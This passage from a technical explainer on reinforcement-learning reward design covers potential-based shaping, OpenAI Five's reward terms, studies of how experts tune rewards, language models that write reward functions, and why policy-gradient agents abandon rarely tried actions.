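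But a designer who already had that value function would hardly need to train the agent. In practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the remaining steps, and used minus that number. In another grid the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There they used

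$$\Phi = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of the five stages completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, without the detours to the flags. Finishing a stage raises the potential by a fifth of $t$.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem identifies the best policy under the shaped reward, but it does not establish whether, or how soon, an agent will find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

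Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in 160 training runs. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal, and it could see only a small area around itself. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and touching the lava ended the attempt with no reward. They compared the sparse reward with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest walkable path. As a control, they tried a bonus like the one that misled the cyclist, which rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalise retreating. The results for the lava task with a seven-by-seven view were as follows.

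| Reward | Success after training | Runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 76% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Bonus for approaching only | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The agents with the approach bonus also failed in all ten runs on an easier task, where an ordinary wall replaced the lava. They went round in loops and collected about 11 in bonuses in an attempt that ran out of time, compared with 2 to 2.5 under the straight-line potential. Both rewards used the same distances and differed only in that the potential-based one penalised moving away.

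The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led the agent through the gap. After about the first 100,000 steps, agents with a sparse reward seldom died, but they mostly ran out of time before they found the way across. The straight-line potential rewarded moving directly toward the goal, even when lava was in the way, and gave no clear benefit over the sparse reward.

It also more than doubled the early deaths, and the rule about end states explains why. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava is also an end state, so its potential must be 0 too. A step into lava halfway to the goal, by straight-line distance, therefore earned an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best safe step earned only about 0.12. Over a whole attempt this advantage disappears, because dying and reaching the goal give the same total extra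 reward and only the goal adds the task's own reward. But an untrained agent has a poor value function and reacts strongly to the immediate extra reward. The guarantee covers the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't protect a real robot from hazards while it learns.

Some failures are still unexplained. On the easier task, when the agent could see only a five-by-five area, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs with the sparse reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the agent was collecting small rewards for standing still. If $s' = s$, the extra reward is $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive when the potential is negative. In the failed runs, an attempt that ran out of time did collect more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. They then raised all the potentials by a constant so that standing still was penalised,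 but two of ten runs still failed to learn. These are small experiments with one set of training parameters, but they show that two rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in whether an agent learns it.

Researchers have recently tried to improve the potential during training. The guarantee allows this, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potentials from a model that interprets images. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates instead. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others, which is plausible because those estimates are inaccurate early in training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward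 during training, and says it is still an open problem how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

Language models can also write whole reward functions, as they did in the recent work on Gran Turismo, but these rewards need not be potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim a guarantee for the rewards it studies. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents endless loops, but the agent may still prefer a worse route that passes the milestone. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task.

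Many engineers accept such risks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler extra rewards with no guarantee. OpenAI Five's developers also used rewards of this kind.

### The terms of OpenAI Five's reward

Berner and colleagues based their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee does not apply. The reward has 21 terms, some given to every hero on the team and others only to the hero responsible.

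| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Gold spent on items without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
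| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Last hit, the blow that kills a computer-controlled unit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny, killing a friendly unit before the enemy can | 0.15 | Hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the building that decides the game, as a fraction of its health | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking "mega creeps", a stronger kind of allied unit | 4 | Team |
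| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Each second outside an assigned lane, a path between the bases | −0.15 | Hero |

The reward function penalises killing enemy heroes and getting last hits, even though both help a team to win, because it already rewards the gold and experience they bring. If a kill brings 300 gold, for instance, the gold alone earns 1.8. The penalties stop the agent from earning too much for one event through several terms. A last hit is still worth about 0.4 after the penalty. The weight of a single term is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the reward encourages an event, and a designer who changes the weight for gold also changes what a kill is worth.

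The agent receives two-thirds of the reward for destroying a tower, shrine or barracks gradually as the building loses health, and the rest when it falls. An attack that only damages a building still brings some reward, so the agent can learn to attack buildings before it can destroy them.

Health follows a curve. A hero with a fraction $x$ of full health has a health value of

$$\frac{x+1-(1-x)^4}{2}$$

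which is 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a healthy one. At a quarter of full health the value is already 0.47, and at three-quarters it is 0.87. With the weight of 2, falling from full health to three-quarters costs 0.25, while losing the last quarter costs 0.93, on top of the penalty for dying. The agent thus has a reason to protect a weak hero more carefully than a strong one. Berner and colleagues set this curve once and never tuned it.

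The health term in OpenAI Five's reward behaves much like a potential, because a hero who loses health and then recovers it ends up with roughly the same total reward as before. The gold term doesn't, because a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it, and even if the team loses the game. With a true potential, that reward would be cancelled by the end of the game. So a policy that collects more gold but wins slightly less often could earn a higher return than one that wins more.

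Two adjustments limit this distortion. One is to subtract the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Without the subtraction, two copies of the agent playing each other could both increase their total reward by prolonging the game and gathering gold without fighting. With it, the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero, so a team gains reward only by doing better than the other team.

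The other adjustment reduces the payments as the game goes on. Heroes grow so powerful that they gather far more gold and kill far more units late in a game than early, and without a correction the training would concentrate on the late game. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the time in minutes since the start. A payment shrinks to 60% after ten minutes, 36% after twenty and about 10% after 45. A barracks, nominally worth more than victory, is worth only 1.3 after half an hour, while victory is still worth 5. In the same way, a hero at the start of a game needs about 830 gold to earn as much as it would for winning, and after 45 minutes it needs about 8,300.

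The scaling also gives the agent a reason to hurry that isn't in Dota 2's rules, because taking a tower at minute twenty earns 40% less reward than taking it at minute ten. OpenAI Five used resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced its style of play, though they do not trace this habit to any one term of the reward.

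### Sharing the reward within a team

Five heroes contribute to a victory, which makes credit assignment harder. Giving each hero only the reward it earns provides clear feedback on its own actions but no reason to help the others. Sharing all rewards equally corrects the incentive, but most of a hero's reward then depends on events elsewhere on the map.

OpenAI introduced a setting called *team spirit*, written $\tau$, which moves between these extremes. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

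$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1, its four teammates earn nothing, and $\tau = 0.3$. The average is 0.2. The hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the total is still 1.

Team spirit, $\tau$, determines which sacrifices are worth making. If a hero gives up a reward of 1 so that a teammate gains 3, the team's average rises by 0.4, and the hero's own reward changes by $-(1-\tau)+0.4\tau$. At $\tau = 0.3$, the hero loses 0.58. The sacrifice increases the hero's reward only when $\tau$ is above about 0.71. With low team spirit, heroes therefore learn to pass up moves that would help the team.

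Nevertheless, OpenAI began with team spirit ($\tau$) at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In small-scale tests, agents with no team spirit learned fastest up to a TrueSkill of about 125. At ratings of 150 and 175, a setting of 0.5 was fastest. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best later still, but the tests did not run long enough to check. Low team spirit probably helps early on because agents have to learn to fight and gather gold before teamwork is of much use, and they learn those skills sooner from an undiluted reward. The team later suspected that the timing of the increase affected how agents coped with one item, the Divine Rapier.

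### Training on victory alone

To find out how much the shaped reward contributed, the team trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game. This agent consistently beat a hand-written program, with a TrueSkill of 155 to the program's 100. The agent with the shaped reward reached the same level with far less experience.

The result surprised Berner and colleagues. OpenAI had written in 2018 that researchers, including its own, generally believed such long tasks would need fundamentally new methods. But the team had also lengthened this agent's horizon from three minutes to about an hour. With the new discount factor of 0.99996, a win 20,000 decisions away keeps about 45% of its value at the first move, instead of almost none. The experiment therefore changed both the reward and the horizon, and training on victory alone would have had little chance of working with the shorter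 horizon.

The agent learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game but was weaker in the opening. This fits the sparse reward, which came only at the end, whereas the shaped reward had given feedback throughout the game. The agent's rating of 155 was also far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. However, this was a small run, so it does not show how well an agent could play with the sparse reward and the full training budget.

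### An improvement that the shaped reward missed

An accident during development revealed a gap between the shaped reward and winning. Early on, the team varied $\tau$ at random among four values. The agent received a different set of 128 learned numbers for each value, so it could observe which one applied. The team soon dropped the experiment, but their surgery tools could not easily remove the input, so they left it fixed on one set, which no longer carried any information about the game.

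While debugging a failed surgery, a team member replaced those numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Changing the numbers in random directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why zeros had a different effect.

They believe that training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward was about the same before and after the change. Training optimises the shaped return, so it does little to favour a change that wins more games but barely affects that return. Winning is one of the 21 terms in the reward, so five extra wins in a hundred games must have added something, but the other terms probably obscured it. The missed improvement was small, roughly one point on the TrueSkill scale. But it involved only 128 of the network's more than 150 million parameters, and nobody had been looking for improvements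 of this kind.

### A reward that needed little change

Despite these gaps, Berner and colleagues report that their initial choice of what to reward in OpenAI Five worked fairly well. The team wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and they say they made only minor tweaks when new versions of Dota 2 came out. This is evidence against the claim that a reward for complex behaviour always needs heavy tuning.

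Sophy's collision penalties had a very different history, perhaps because Gran Turismo gave no signal for whether a collision was fair. An agent could therefore win races by driving in ways that the reward allowed but the stewards did not. Dota 2 itself determines who has won, and most of what OpenAI rewarded also helps a team to win. An agent that neglected the game to collect one kind of reward would usually fall behind its opponent, and would then lose part of its gain because the enemy's rewards were subtracted from its own.

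OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence about the exact weights. The team tested few alternatives because full-scale runs were too expensive, and it logged improvements to the weights among the minor changes that it did not list individually. It repeatedly adjusted team spirit and the discount factor, which also alter what the agent maximises.

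## How rewards are tuned, and what the tuning costs

OpenAI could test only a few alternative weights for its Dota 2 reward. Designers of smaller systems usually test many. They write a weighted sum, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change a weight and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged their reward by watching the trained agent, and seven had changed theirs because the agent was exploiting a loophole. A survey of published rewards for driving found that all of them had been designed by trial and error.

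Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes this loop for a game character that has to reach a goal behind two walls. An agent rewarded only for getting there quickly scraped along the walls, which looks wrong in a game. The usual fix is to add a style reward for keeping clear of the walls:

$$R = A\,R_{\text{style}} + B\,R_{\text{task}}$$

If $A$ is too small compared with $B$, the agent keeps scraping along the walls. If $A$ is too large, the agent goes to the spot furthest from any wall and ignores the goal. The designer has to find a ratio in between, and each attempt can take hours of training.

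Microsoft Research tried replacing the ratio with a limit that is easier to interpret. If the agent loses one point per second, for example, a task reward of −15 means it took 15 seconds, so the designer can set the limit as the slowest acceptable time. During training, a program raises the weight on style while the agent is comfortably within the limit and lowers it as the agent slows down. In tests, the agent kept further from the walls when it had more time, and hardly changed its path when the limit left no time to spare. The designer still decides how much speed to give up for style, but no longer has to guess which ratio will achieve that.

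### Why each test is slow and hard to interpret

Training a production version of Gran Turismo Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, according to Ma, Subramanian and colleagues. If a reward has seven weights, trying one higher and one lower value of each, changing one weight at a time, takes 15 runs including the original, or about 150 days on the same equipment. Testing every combination of those values would take 2,187 runs.

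Designers can save time by stopping runs early, but the setting that does best early on may not do best by the end. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, compared values of the learning rate, the step size $\alpha$ in the first section's update rule. A rate of 0.001 gave the best results after a billion steps, but not by the end of training. The ranking of reward settings can also change during training, as it did with team spirit in OpenAI's small tests.

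The results are also noisy, because each run starts from random weights and explores at random. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, one of ten runs with the same sparse reward never learned. A designer who had trained only that agent might well have blamed the reward. Running every test with three random seeds would increase the 150 days above to 450.

The effect of a weight also depends on settings outside the reward. Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms and cannot leave it. One room gives a reward of 15 at once and ends the episode. The other gives 0.1 per step until time runs out. If the time limit is 100 steps, the second room gives at most 10, so the first is better. If the limit is 200 steps, the second room gives up to 20 and becomes better. Changing the discount factor can also change the best policy while the weights stay the same, because it alters how much later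 rewards count.

### Hand-set learning rates before The International

OpenAI tuned its agent under severe time pressure before The International, a major Dota 2 tournament held in August 2018. The agent was very good, but the team doubted it could beat the best human players. In the final few days, they tried risky changes, hoping for a surprising improvement, and repeatedly reset the learning rate by hand. The agent lost both its games.

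Berner and colleagues list the episode among the project's "bloopers" and conclude that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is not the best way to choose such settings. The team came to call such frantic searches "designing skyscrapers". The losses don't prove that the changes were harmful, because the unaltered agent never played those matches. Sony AI's equally hurried change to Sophy's collision penalties turned out better.

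OpenAI had more time but no computing power to spare for separate experiments. It tried changes on the main training run, keeping some and reversing others, which made it hard to tell which ones had helped. At one stage, the agent's five heroes always moved together along one lane and gave up the resources in the others. The team assigned heroes to lanes at random and added the penalty for leaving them. When it later compared agents trained with and without the assignments, it found little benefit, at least early in training. A second agent with a six-minute horizon matched OpenAI Five's skill, so the earlier extension to 14 minutes had not been essential.

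### The same reward under different algorithms

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward's success depends on the rest of the training set-up. Their test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step but works only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with a 10% chance at each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, so a good agent drinks when thirsty and otherwise goes to the food and eats.

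A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and discarded combinations that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training, then changed the discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again.

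To compare two rankings, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of rewards and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a $\tau$ of 0.07, so the rankings agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a $\tau$ of 0.11.

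Booth and colleagues also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations between the algorithms' results ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In ten runs with one of these rewards, agents trained with DDQN averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode, while agents trained with A2C averaged almost none. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, a difference that was still large but smaller than the first ten runs had suggested.

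These correlations probably overstate the problem a careful designer would face. The rankings include many poor rewards, and they depend on how fast an agent learned as well as how it behaved in the end. The same reward was the best of the 107 for both A2C and another algorithm, PPO. It was the true goal itself, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step.

### How thirty experts designed a reward

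Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The first twelve struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the others used a four-by-four grid. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the true goal, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

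To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated a nearly optimal policy for each one and measured how well that policy met the true goal. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did so in every layout. The other 16, or 53%, would have led to the wrong behaviour in some layouts even with a perfect learning algorithm.

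The researchers also looked for *overfitting*, meaning here that a reward suits one algorithm or group of settings at the expense of others. They took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, then retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 of the 22 cases (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the submitted one under at least one algorithm. One participant's rejected reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode under DDQN, while the submitted one gave 0.2.

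This definition of overfitting is broad, since one better result under one of three algorithms is enough to meet it, and nobody had asked the participants for a reward that would work with other algorithms. But a team that replaces its algorithm may have to tune the reward again. Overfitting can also mislead researchers by making a new algorithm look worse than the old one for which the reward was tuned.

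### Sensible steps that add up to a bad result

Of the experts, 83% chose their rewards by judging how good each state was. One ranked the states and gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. The order is sensible, since the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, which also depends on how long it spends in each state.

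Suppose the agent has just drunk. It can stay at the water and keep drinking, or walk to the food. If it reaches the food before thirst returns, it can eat for about ten steps on average, and must then walk back hungry and thirsty. Ignoring discounting, the rewards are roughly as follows.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, at 0.3 per step | 0.9 | 2.7 |
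| Eating for ten steps, at 1 per step | 10 | 10 |
| Walking back, at −1 per step | −3 | −9 |
| **Total for the trip** | **7.9** | **3.7** |
| **Drinking for the same number of steps** | **4.8** | **8.4** |

The trip earns more than drinking when the food is close, but when the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, drinking earns more than twice as much, even though the agent stays hungry throughout. The table also overstates what the longer trip earns, because the chance of covering nine steps before thirst returns is only $0.9^9$, or about 39%. A designer who tested the reward only with the food nearby would miss this problem. With the true goal as the reward, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0 at either distance.

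Only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards adding up over time. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water. Yet this participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food was far away.

### Checking a reward before training

The table shows the mistake without any training because it compares total rewards for whole trajectories, which are an agent's sequences of states and actions. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of check into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and a second ranking orders them by the return calculated from the reward function and discount factor. The score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, corrected for ties.

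For example, suppose a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this car above the parked one, while most people would rank it below. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the car that sometimes crashes) form six pairs. The rankings agree on five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if all trajectories start in the same way, because it changes all their returns by the same amount.

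Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it, and they found the task less demanding when they had the score. However, the researchers had used the true goal both to rank the trajectories and to judge the choices, so the study shows that people can use the score but doesn't test whether they can supply a reliable ranking. Someone also has to choose varied trajectories, since a set without any reckless driving can't show that a reward encourages it.

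In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, which was to choose all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All eleven practitioners could see the returns their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

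The groups were so small that one person could change the result. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which would happen if one reward worked every time and the other four almost never did. Participants adjusted the weights almost as often with the score as without it, 44 times on average compared with 50. Even the better group's rewards did much worse than the one that comes with Lunar Lander, which produced a successful landing every time.

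### Learning the weights from comparisons

Because tuning by hand remained so laborious, the 2026 study also had a program choose the weights. The program receives pairs of trajectories and a record of which one someone preferred, and it maximises a smooth version of the alignment score:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,y\,\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the return, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$. The constant $\alpha$, which is not the learning rate, sets how sharply the function responds to differences in return. If the trajectory the person rejected has a much higher return, the tanh curve is almost flat, so the pair has little influence on the weights. The usual method of learning from preferences gives such pairs a strong influence, even if the person made a mistake.

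On Lunar Lander, the new method had a success rate of 70% and the usual one 50%. But the ten runs of each varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. The new method's standard error of 0.12 implies that single runs typically differed from their average by almost 40 percentage points, so a designer would have learned very little from comparing one run of each method.

The method had a clearer effect in Gran Turismo 7. The researchers gave the program 1,429 pairs of laps and marked the faster lap in each pair as preferred. The program raised the weight on progress from 1, the default, to 7. The average lap time on the Sarthe track fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds, and fewer cars failed to complete a lap. With 118 other comparisons, the researchers produced aggressive and timid drivers. The aggressive drivers had more collisions and left the track more often than agents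 with the default reward, but they did not finish significantly higher. In all these races, people had already chosen the terms of the reward and which weights the program could change.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

A language model can also choose the terms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built Eureka, a system that gives GPT-4 a short description of a task and the simulator's code, and asks it to write 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains an agent on each one and scores the agents with a *fitness function*, a measure of success that a person has supplied. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a record of how the value of each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 candidate rewards per task.

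Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka could try hundreds of candidate rewards, and it chose among them using the same measure that was used to compare it with the experts. On several tasks, it did even better when it started from the expert's reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying the variables that matter but worse at combining them into a reward, which fits the mistakes in Hungry Thirsty.

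Eureka still depends on a person to define success, and that definition can be incomplete. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the reward. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly than the one with the best fitness score, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its steadier and safer gait.

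Hundreds of training runs are practical in a fast robot simulator but not in Gran Turismo, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues reduced the amount of training. Their system uses a vision model's comparisons in place of a fitness function. Before training any agents, it uses the alignment score to discard rewards that conflict with comparisons from earlier rounds. It then trains agents on the remaining rewards for only a fifth of the usual time. From the second round on, it also reuses driving data from the previous round's best agent.

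These savings carry risks. If the vision model misjudges some drivers in one round, the filter may throw out good rewards in the next. Short training runs may favour a reward that agents learn from quickly over one that produces a better driver in the end. Even so, the final agents were competitive with Sophy. The system also relied on people to comment after each round and to clearly name and explain the game's data before it was given to the language model.

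### Asking people about imagined trajectories

In medicine or public health, even a few trials of a bad reward may be too dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, developed a method that produces a reward without running an agent, starting from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, generate a discussion of what people might care about and then a short list of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The stakeholder model also estimates a likely range for each feature.

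The method then makes up trajectories by choosing a random total for each feature within its range. A person or a language model judges which of two trajectories is better, for example one with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or one with more cases under looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, and the method searches for pairs that rewards fitting the earlier answers would rank differently. The answers determine the weights in a weighted sum of the features, which can serve as the reward for training an agent.

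Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They used the language model Gemini 3, and used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each new reward agreed with the known one. In one test, Gemini 3 answered the questions itself, using a description of the aims that a careful person might write. On one of the insulin tasks, the resulting reward scored 0.85, while a reward that Gemini 3 wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one of the traffic tasks, the directly written reward scored 0.27, while the reward from the new method scored about zero.

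Gemini 3 could write a reward directly when the aim was simple. Given a very detailed description of the known reward, it scored a perfect 1.00 on the traffic task whose only goal was a high average speed. With an equally detailed description, it scored only 0.17 on the task that balanced speed against safe distances between cars. The new method scored 0.20 on that task, so neither approach found the right trade-off.

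The researchers did not train agents on the new rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation. An agent trained on a high-scoring reward might still find a loophole that did not appear in the 500 test trajectories. No people answered the questions, and it is unclear how well they could judge the imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. Officials at a health agency using the method would still have to decide how many critical cases would justify a longer lockdown, or write a description clear enough for a language model to answer for them.

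## Why an agent stops trying a new feature too early

An agent with a well-tuned reward can still give up on a feature before it has learned to use it, as the delivery robot did when its first few pushes failed to open the hatch. Many features lower an agent's return until it learns to use them well, and training responds to the current return, however much the agent might gain with practice.

### How a rare action stays rare

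When the policy chooses from a list of actions, the network usually gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Let $Q(a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in the current situation. The value of the situation is the average over the policy's choices, $V = \sum_b \pi(b)\,Q(b)$. A small rise in $z_a$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers the probability of every other action $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. With the $Q$ values held fixed, the effect on $V$ is

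$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,Q(b) = \pi(a)\,\bigl(Q(a)-V\bigr)$$

This is the average push that policy-gradient training gives to the action's score. The bracket has the same role as in the first section's update rule, but the push is also proportional to $\pi(a)$, because the agent learns about an action mainly by trying it. Training therefore does very little to correct the score of an excellent action that the agent almost never takes.

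Suppose a game adds a shield spell. If a hero casts it just before an enemy's strongest attack, the return rises by 2. At any other time the spell wastes energy and the return falls by 0.5. A strong attack is coming in 5% of situations, and not casting changes nothing. A skilled agent casts only at the right moments and gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per decision on average. An agent that can't yet tell the situations apart gets

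$$0.05 \times 2 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = -0.375$$

each time it casts. Training is right to make this agent cast less often, since never casting is the best policy for an agent that can't recognise the right moment. Casting breaks even once one cast in five is well timed, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5. But the agent has to learn what a good moment looks like from its own casts, and those are becoming rarer.

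| Chance of casting | Well-timed casts in 100,000 decisions | Average push towards casting at a good moment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.002 |

The last column assumes that the network has already learned to recognise a good moment to cast the spell. Even then, the push at a 0.1% chance of casting is 250 times weaker than at 50%. The network also uses the same weights in every situation, so losses from casting the spell in common situations tend to lower its score in the rare situations where it is useful.

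The factor $\pi(a)$ also slows the decline. If each update moves the scores by a hundredth of the average push, the chance of casting falls from 50% to 10% in about 1,800 updates, but takes about 120,000 to fall from 1% to 0.1%. The chance never reaches zero, so the agent could recover with unlimited training, but training ends at some point. Many training programs also enlarge small gradients, which can make the decline much faster than this calculation suggests.

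### Agents that learned to stay away

OpenAI met this problem when it transferred actions in Dota 2 from hand-written scripts to the agent. Training occasionally became unstable, even when the team added actions gradually. For example, Berner and colleagues write that the agent "might quickly learn never to take a new action" and so never explore the few circumstances in which it helps. The agent could then also fail to learn, or unlearn, other parts of the game that depend on using the action well. The researchers don't name the action or say how often this happened.

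OpenAI had less reason to risk replacing the scripts once the agent was winning. When the agent beat the world champions, scripts still bought its items, decided which abilities to improve and controlled the courier. OpenAI believed the agent could eventually do better without them, but it was already stronger than any human team.

Something similar happened with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster in Dota 2. Early in training, the heroes were far too weak to fight it, and by the time they were strong enough, the agent had learned never to approach it. The reward for gaining the Aegis from Roshan was as large as the reward for winning, but the agent never collected it, so the reward could not influence its behaviour.

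OpenAI made early fights with Roshan easier by setting Roshan's health in training games at random between zero and the full amount. If every value is equally likely, a team that can remove only a tenth of Roshan's full health before retreating will win about one fight in ten. The agent can therefore learn the benefit of killing Roshan before it can beat Roshan at full health. Berner and colleagues don't compare agents trained with and without this change, so its effect is unknown.

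Something very similar happened in a hobby project. In 2023 the programmer Peter Whidden published a video about an agent he had trained to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which players catch creatures, raise their levels and use them in battles. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the reward depended partly on the total level of the creatures the player was carrying. At a Pokémon Center, a building where players can heal their creatures, the agent used a computer to put a few of them into storage, which sharply reduced the total level and therefore the reward. After that the agent avoided Pokémon Centers altogether, so it missed the benefit of healing its creatures there until Whidden changed the reward.

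The same agent also had trouble with Brock, the first of the game's major opponents, because it kept using attacks that barely hurt his rock-type creatures. It learned how to win after an attempt in which its creature had run out of uses for every other attack, so the agent had to try a water-based one, which works well against rock types.

These accounts fit the calculation well, but they are anecdotes. Nobody trained matching agents that differed only in whether their first experience of the feature was bad. Researchers have run controlled tests on closely related problems in much simpler environments.

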